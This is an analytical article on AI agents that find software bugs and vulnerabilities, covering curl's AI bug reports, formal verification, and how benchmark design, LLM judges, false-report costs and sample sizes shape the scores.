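| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
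| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

91% of the reports were correct if any real bug counts, but 11% were if only vulnerabilities count. The maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so somewhat more of these reports would have counted a year earlier. The report that was completely wrong recommended a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described.

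Stenberg thinks the reports are high quality, but says AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into. Similarly, most reports in *PROBE* described real bugs, but few matched the ones that maintainers fixed. Obscure flaws can matter more in security, because attackers deliberately create conditions that ordinary users never encounter. Even so, all five of curl's confirmed vulnerabilities were low severity, and Stenberg is considering whether to stay in the programme.

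Careful filtering can reduce the burden on maintainers. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### Crashes, money and the choice of target

The numbers may be large partly because many security flaws have an unusually clear oracle. About two-thirds of the vulnerability records that Anthropic lists by public CVE number involve memory errors, such as writing data past the end of the space reserved for it. Standard tools can turn these errors into crashes. Developers could use crashes to find flaws in bulk well before language models were good at it. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which runs fuzzers on open-source projects, had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 flaws by August 2023.

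Crashes can't be the whole explanation, though. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system that read the code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 8% were in the categories that tools like OSS-Fuzz handle well. Most of the others were flaws such as missing permission checks, which don't make a program crash. The main weakness of this evidence is that NOVA's own pipeline confirmed the findings, and outsiders couldn't check them because its developers at Palo Alto Networks had not named any of the affected projects.

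Evidence from curl supports the same conclusion. The maintainers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources in roughly the first ten months of 2026, and Stenberg estimates that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of them.

Security flaws have a fairly clear oracle even when nothing crashes. Almost no program should let a stranger read a customer's private files, so an agent can often prove a flaw is real by carrying out the attack. Missing permission checks can be less clear-cut, because the agent has to work out who should be allowed to do what.

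Money also makes a difference, as in *CyberGym-E2E*, where Claude Opus 4.6 found many more vulnerabilities without the $10 limit. Large companies can spend far more than that on a single important program. Anthropic's May update and dashboard don't give the cost of the scans, so we can't compare their cost per confirmed bug with the roughly $10 in the Python study.

The choice of target probably matters at least as much. In a benchmark, an agent has to find particular bugs in particular programs, while a scan of many projects can count any bug in any of them. Suppose 1,000 projects contain 100 vulnerabilities each, and an agent finds 5% of them. It will report 5,000 real vulnerabilities and miss 95,000. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 candidates, an average of at most 23 per project. Sol's best run in *PROBE* produced about 414 findings per project,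 although those included bugs of every kind. A scan can therefore report a large total and still have low recall, and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these scans missed.

Newer models are clearly better at this work, as Mozilla's experience suggests. But comparing its two versions of Firefox doesn't isolate the model's effect, because the code also changed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

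Anthropic concludes that finding vulnerabilities has become easy relative to fixing them. This is compatible with finding bugs being harder than writing patches, because fixing includes more than the patch itself. Writing a patch was rarely the obstacle for the models in *CyberGym-E2E*, but fixing a flaw in an open-source project also means confirming the report, agreeing on its importance, checking that the patch breaks nothing else, and releasing a new version. Volunteers do much of this work. Companies that control their own code can move faster, and such companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

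In the curl project, Stenberg found some of the AI's suggested patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. A model that finds bugs faster than people can check them may therefore shift the bottleneck from finding bugs to checking them.

### When the specification is exact

An agent can avoid much of the argument over what counts as a bug if somebody states the correct behaviour precisely enough for a computer to check. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. This kind of work used to be extremely slow; proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

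The proofs for a library for RISC-V chips, for example, show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Trying to prove a property can also expose bugs, because the proof can't succeed while the program violates that property. In some of the libraries, Claude had to patch bugs before it could complete the proof.

The absence of memory errors is a convenient property to prove because nearly every program should have it. Proving that the shop calculates its totals correctly would take more preparation, because somebody would first have to specify its discounts exactly.

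## How the design of a benchmark sets its score

Few programs come with a specification that a computer can check, so benchmark builders have to decide which bugs to include, which reports match them, and how long an agent may search. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of model. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found between 15% and 48% of the same 124 bugs, depending on how many steps it could take, whether it had access to documents and source code, and whether it reasoned at length before acting.

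### Injected, accidental and historical bugs

The easiest way to get many bugs is to generate them automatically. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign. Researchers have long used mutants to grade test suites, assuming that a suite that catches more mutants will also catch more real bugs.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this assumption with 230,000 mutants and 357 real bugs from five Java programs. For each real bug, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a single test that exposed the bug. For 73% of the bugs, that test also caught mutants that the rest of the suite missed, so a developer trying to catch those mutants would have had a reason to write it. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutants to show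 such a link, and the remaining 17% had no link to mutants. Suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code each suite ran.

This is good evidence that mutants can rank test suites. But an agent that finds 60% of injected bugs may not find 60% of real ones, because every score could shift without changing the ranking. Scores may also depend on who makes the bugs. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real bugs, but that bugs planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones.

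Mutants may be too easy for language models to detect. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models the specification and code of hardware components and asked whether the code was correct. For 42 components, the benchmark has both a mutant and a real bug, which a language model had introduced when it tried to write the component. In 504 judgments of each kind, the models missed the real bug 28 times (5.6%) and the mutant 9 times (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a mutant is visible as a single slip, while code containing a model's own mistake looks right throughout. All 12 models judged the same 42 real bugs, so a few unusually subtle ones could account for much of the difference. The models also only read the code, and the gap might differ for agents that operate a program.

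Having a language model inject the bugs doesn't clearly solve this. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found no clear evidence that such bugs were more or less subtle than those injected by a conventional tool. It also examined 65 mutants (programs with an injected change) that an extended set of tests had failed to detect, and 9 (14%) behaved exactly like the original program. If a benchmark counts such changes as bugs, no agent can find them, and every score is too low.

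A few such entries can badly distort the results. Mahmud's initial list of 120 buggy components included six that had correct logic and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss. Benchmark builders should therefore recheck the bugs that agents miss most often before treating them as hard.

*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of bug injection in the cloud software OpenStack, lists four checks for an injected bug: the altered program can run, the change stays within its intended scope, normal use executes the altered code, and executing it has an observable effect. An agent that only operates the program cannot detect a bug that fails either of the last two checks.

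Historical bugs are real, but they are also a selected group. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and could use only 357, because they needed versions that compiled, a test that exposed the bug, and a fix that they could separate from unrelated changes. Bugs that are hard to test were probably more likely to be excluded. The accidental bugs in *GBQA* were selected differently, because an agent had to notice each one before it could be listed.

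Whatever the source of the bugs, researchers should test agents on the buggy program itself. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined whether tests that run more of a program's code also catch more bugs. The correlation was moderate and sometimes strong when models wrote the tests from bug-free code, but it didn't hold when they wrote them from buggy code. In one case, the model mistook a bug for intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

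Since each source of bugs has its own bias, a benchmark would ideally include bugs from at least two sources in the same programs and give a separate score for each. If the scores differed widely, readers would know not to generalise from either.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

Researchers know exactly how many bugs they have planted, and they can use this to estimate how many others a program contains. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, attribute the method to Mills. It assumes that a tester who finds a certain share of the planted bugs has found about the same share of the natural ones:

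total natural bugs = natural bugs found × planted bugs / planted bugs found

In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a team plants 100 bugs, and testing finds 73 of them along with 219 natural ones. The estimated total is 219 × 100 / 73 = 300 natural bugs, which would leave 81 undetected.

In BugGym, GPT-6 Astra found 31 of the 48 planted bugs and 11 unplanned ones. The game would then contain 11 × 48 / 31 ≈ 17 unplanned bugs, six of which Astra missed. The four models tested the same game, so their results should lead to similar estimates:

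| Model | Planted bugs found | Unplanned bugs found | Estimated unplanned bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 | 15 |

Three of the estimates are close, but Luna's must be too low if the judge was right about the 11 unplanned bugs that Astra found. Luna found 44% of the planted bugs but at most 27% of the unplanned ones (3 / 11), so the two kinds weren't equally easy for it to find.

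If a tester finds each planted bug with probability *p* and each natural bug with probability *q*, the formula gives, on average, about *q* / *p* times the true number of natural bugs. In BugGym, *q* could be higher or lower than *p*. Each planted bug appears in only one trial, while a natural bug can turn up in many. For example, a spot where characters get stuck could affect several quests. Astra reported each natural bug it found about three times on average. The extra chances to find natural bugs would make the estimate too high. On the other hand, the agent is sent to the quest with the planted bug, while some natural bugs may lie in places that no quest requires it to visit, which would make the estimate too low.

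The three similar estimates don't rule out a large error, because the models may all overlook the same bugs. For example, the game might have 11 obvious unplanned bugs that Astra always finds and 100 obscure ones, each of which it has a 1% chance of finding. Astra would then find 12 on average, and the formula would put the total at about 19 instead of 111.

Planting bugs of varied difficulty might help. In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, researchers injected bugs into 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, making 408 versions with one injected bug each. They then measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. The injected bugs varied widely in how hard they were to find, as did the programs' own bugs, so planted bugs can be as obscure as natural ones. But getting the right proportions of easy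 and hard bugs would require knowing how obscure the undiscovered bugs are.

The estimate is still useful as a rough minimum if readers can see what it assumes. A simple check for BugGym would be to count the different unplanned bugs that all the models found together. If there were more than 17, Astra's estimate would be too low.

### Deciding whether a report matches a bug

Most of these benchmarks rely on a language model to judge reports, so the judge's mistakes become part of the score. The builders of three benchmarks compared their judges with people, but they measured different things:

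| Judge | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *GBQA* | Ratings of reports | Correlation of 0.903 |
| *PROBE* | Whether two reports describe the same bug | 98.8% precision, 97.6% recall |
| GUIJudge | Whether an agent detected a bug | 97.12% recall |
| Three plain language models, on GUIJudge's task | Whether an agent detected a bug | 53.85% to 67.31% recall |

The correlation is the least informative of these results. The judge in *GBQA* rates how well a report fits a known bug from 0 to 1, and the report counts as a match if the rating reaches a threshold. Correlation measures whether the judge's ratings rise and fall with people's ratings, but the score depends on whether the judge's ratings reach the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.7 and people would rate four reports 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, only one should match. A judge that rates every report 0.15 higher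 than people do correlates perfectly with them but accepts three of the four. Correlation also doesn't show whether the judge mostly errs by accepting wrong reports, which raises an agent's recall, or by rejecting correct ones, which lowers it.

The figures for *PROBE* avoid this problem. *PROBE* tested its matcher on 17,177 pairs of reports, of which experts had identified 67 as true matches. A matcher that always answered "no" would have been right 99.6% of the time, so *PROBE* reports precision and recall instead of the share of correct answers.

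Even a precise matcher can make a noticeable number of mistakes when true matches are rarer than in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run produced 8,285 reports on projects with an average of 123 recorded bugs, which makes roughly a million pairs of a report and a recorded bug. In the test, each run of the matcher accepted at most one wrong pair in 17,177. At that rate, about 60 of the run's 555 or so matching reports could be wrong. The true number may be much smaller, because the matcher only made mistakes on pairs where it was debatable whether one fix would resolve both bugs.

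The procedure a judge model follows can greatly affect an agent's score. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, used as a plain judge, recognised 60% of the detections that human reviewers had identified, while the same model in GUIJudge recognised 97%. GUIJudge first finds the part of the trajectory that bears on the bug, and without this step it recognised only 77%. An agent that correctly reported 50 bugs would get credit for about 30 of them from the plain judge, so switching to GUIJudge could look like a large improvement in the agent.

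GUIJudge slightly overcounts detections overall. Its F1 of 93.95% implies a precision of about 91%, so it would credit about 107 detections for every 100 that people counted. Chen and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the agents' reports but removed the relevant evidence from the trajectories. GUIJudge then credited no detections, so a plausible report is evidently not enough on its own.

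A benchmark should also require the report to explain the bug. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy components, but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them. If a benchmark requires only a verdict, an agent that flags nearly everything gets credit for many bugs it hasn't understood.

In Mahmud's results, accuracy also rose by an average of 8 percentage points in three of the weaker models when they wrote their reason before their verdict instead of after it. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because the model usually gave the same wrong answer each time. These models were reviewing hardware code, but the findings may well apply to models that judge bug reports. To test this, builders should compare the judge's decisions with human decisions on a random sample of reports, including rejected ones, and publish how often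 the judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a report.

### The price of a false report

Ranking agents by recall alone can favour those that report too many false bugs. In Mahmud's benchmark, GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of the buggy components and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5%, so GPT-4.1 would rank higher. But few engineers would choose GPT-4.1, because it rejected 59% of the correct components, while Haiku rejected 2%.

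Jiang and colleagues defend their use of recall by arguing that people can filter out false reports efficiently. That depends on how many reports there are and how long each one takes to check. The cost of checking, per real bug, is

cost per real bug = cost of checking one report / share of reports that are real

For example, if a person needs 15 minutes to check each report and a third of the reports are real, each real bug takes 45 minutes of work. If 15% are real, as in the test of WebProber on academics' websites, each takes 100 minutes.

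These times may be acceptable for a small game, but they add up in a large audit. At 15 minutes each, checking the 8,285 reports from Sol's best run in *PROBE* would take about 2,070 hours, roughly a working year. Most of those reports probably describe real bugs, but somebody has to check them all to find out which ones do.

Using models as checkers is cheaper, but it can still cost far more than the search for bugs. The panel of models in *PROBE* cost $0.86 per report. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 2,774 reports for $15, and having the panel check them all would cost about $2,400, or 160 times as much.

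*AnyPoC* (2026) calls this a "human-validation bottleneck" because agents produce more reports, both true and false, when given more computation, but people can't check any more of them than before. It proposes that an agent back up each report with a test that demonstrates the bug. This would save reviewers from having to reproduce the problem, but such a test is difficult to write. A test also can't settle whether the behaviour is wrong when the intended behaviour is in dispute, as with the Easter function whose maintainers wanted it to return dates other than Sundays.

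The argument for recall is therefore reasonable for *GBQA*, where agents probably filed few reports, but not for audits that produce thousands. For those, researchers could measure recall on a fixed number of reports per program, such as the ten each agent is most confident in, so that an agent gains nothing by reporting everything that looks odd. They could also give the precision of each agent's full list, counting any real bug as correct.

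### What a small sample can tell

*GBQA* has 124 bugs, and the best agent found 60. If its builders had collected another 124 bugs in the same way, the agent would probably have found a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a share *p* of *n* bugs, the usual approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.484 ± 0.088

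or about 40% to 57%. For the 31 of 48 planted bugs that Astra found in BugGym, the range is about 51% to 78%. The two ranges overlap, although the benchmarks differ so much that their scores aren't comparable anyway.

Both ranges are probably too narrow because they treat every bug as independent. An agent that gets stuck early in a game may miss all the bugs in that game, so four bugs in one game carry less information than four bugs in different games. If each program has *m* bugs and results within a program have a correlation of *ρ*, the range widens by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). *GBQA* has about four bugs per game. If we assume a correlation of 0.2, which is plausible but not measured, its range widens to about 37% to 60%.

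Clustering matters even more when programs contain many bugs. The 2,457 recorded bugs in *PROBE* come from only 20 projects, and recall varied widely between them. Even if results for bugs in the same project had a correlation of 0.05, the full set would provide about as much information as 350 independent bugs. Adding programs would therefore usually improve the precision of the score more than adding bugs to each program.

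Comparisons between agents can be more precise than these ranges suggest, because the agents face the same bugs. Researchers can ignore the bugs that both agents found or both missed, and test whether one agent found more of the rest than chance would explain. In BugGym, Astra found five more planted bugs than Sol. The strongest evidence for Astra would be if it found all of Sol's bugs and five others. Even then, if chance alone decided which agent found each of those five, the same agent would find them all with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6%. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so Astra's lead could be luck. Outsiders can make such comparisons only if researchers publish which bugs each agent found.

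Relying on a single run adds further uncertainty, since an agent doesn't find the same bugs every time. In ten runs of Luna on *PROBE*, recall had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point, but *PROBE* has about 20 times as many bugs as *GBQA*. On a small benchmark, variation between runs could easily amount to several points.

### Budgets, tries and hints

Test conditions affect *GBQA* scores heavily but affect the ranking of the models much less. Among the models in thinking mode, Claude Opus 4.6 came first and Qwen3.5 397B second at every step budget, both with and without documents and code. A benchmark can therefore be a fairly good guide to which model is better even if its percentages don't predict well how many bugs a model would find elsewhere.

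Counting repeated tries can change how agents compare. When Chen and colleagues counted the results of three tries instead of one, average F1 rose by about 17 percentage points for general models and 12 for coding agents, which narrowed the gap between them. But a company that ran an agent three times would have to pay for three runs and sort through three sets of reports. A fairer comparison might give one agent three short sessions and the other a single session of the same total length.

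Hints can matter even more than extra tries. In Active-SWE, GLM-5.2 nearly always failed when it had to review a whole project instead of a short list of files. BugGym also gives a hint by sending the agent to a particular quest. A test that skips part of the search can usefully isolate other skills, but its score shouldn't be called the share of bugs an agent finds "on its own". Benchmark builders could show the effect of a hint by rerunning a sample of tasks without it.

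### Leaked answers

A model may also have seen the answers in training, especially if the benchmark uses historical bugs, because their fixes are public. *PROBE* looked for signs of this by checking whether agents did better on bugs that maintainers had fixed earlier in the 18-month period. If a model's training data ended partway through the period, it could have included the earlier fixes but not the later ones.

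They found no convincing sign of such a pattern. Developers had published training cutoff dates for seven of the ten models, and all seven dates fell within the period. The other three have no published cutoff and came out after the period ended, so their training data might include every fix. The test couldn't detect that, because early and late bugs would be equally familiar to them. One of the three, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had the highest F1 of any model that audited all 20 projects.

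Building new programs keeps the answers out of models' training data only until someone publishes the programs. Jiang and colleagues' paper lists the three bugs in CASTLE along with the steps to reproduce them, so the training data of later models may include it. BugGym uses an unpublished game, which protects the answers but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. A compromise would be to release some of the programs and keep the rest private for testing new models.

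Answers can also leak within a task. Mahmud removed tasks that gave away the answer, for example through a comment marking the correct line of code. In *PROBE*, the agents had no access to the project's later history or to the internet.

### Missing human scores

The published results for *GBQA* and BugGym cover only models. Without a human score, readers can't tell whether 48% is poor, because a professional tester with 500 commands per game might find 30% of the bugs or 90%.

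Among the studies described so far, the tests of TITAN and WebProber come closest to providing a human score. TITAN found several times as many bugs as three professional testers, but the testers were concentrating on finishing the quests. Ye and colleagues searched websites by hand, but only to see what WebProber had missed, and they didn't work under the same limits as the agent.

A fair comparison would also need a neutral list of bugs. *GBQA* lists only bugs that an agent noticed, so a human tester would get no credit for bugs that agents tend to overlook. *PROBE*'s list has the opposite bias, since the maintainers would score 100% by definition, after 18 months of work and with help from their users. Judges would have to check every report from both people and agents and add any new bugs to the list before calculating recall.

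This wouldn't take much work for a benchmark of small games. If a tester took ten seconds per command, 500 commands in each of 30 games would take about 42 hours. Testers differ in skill, so several would be needed, but five would take only about 210 hours in total, plus the time to check their reports.

### A checklist for benchmark scores

These questions apply both to reading a published score and to designing a benchmark:

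- Did the bugs arise by accident, did someone inject them, or did they come from a project's history? Does the agent do equally well on bugs from another source?
- Has someone confirmed that every bug is real and that an agent with the same tools can trigger and observe it?
- Do real bugs outside the list count towards precision, recall or neither?
- How often does the judge accept wrong reports, and how often does it reject correct ones?
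- How many reports does a person have to check for each real bug?
- How wide is the confidence interval, after allowing for bugs that share a program?
- How many steps, how much time and how many tries did the agent have, and could it read the documentation or source code?
- Did the instructions narrow down where to look?
- Could the model have seen the bugs or their fixes in training?
- How many of the bugs did human testers find under the same conditions?
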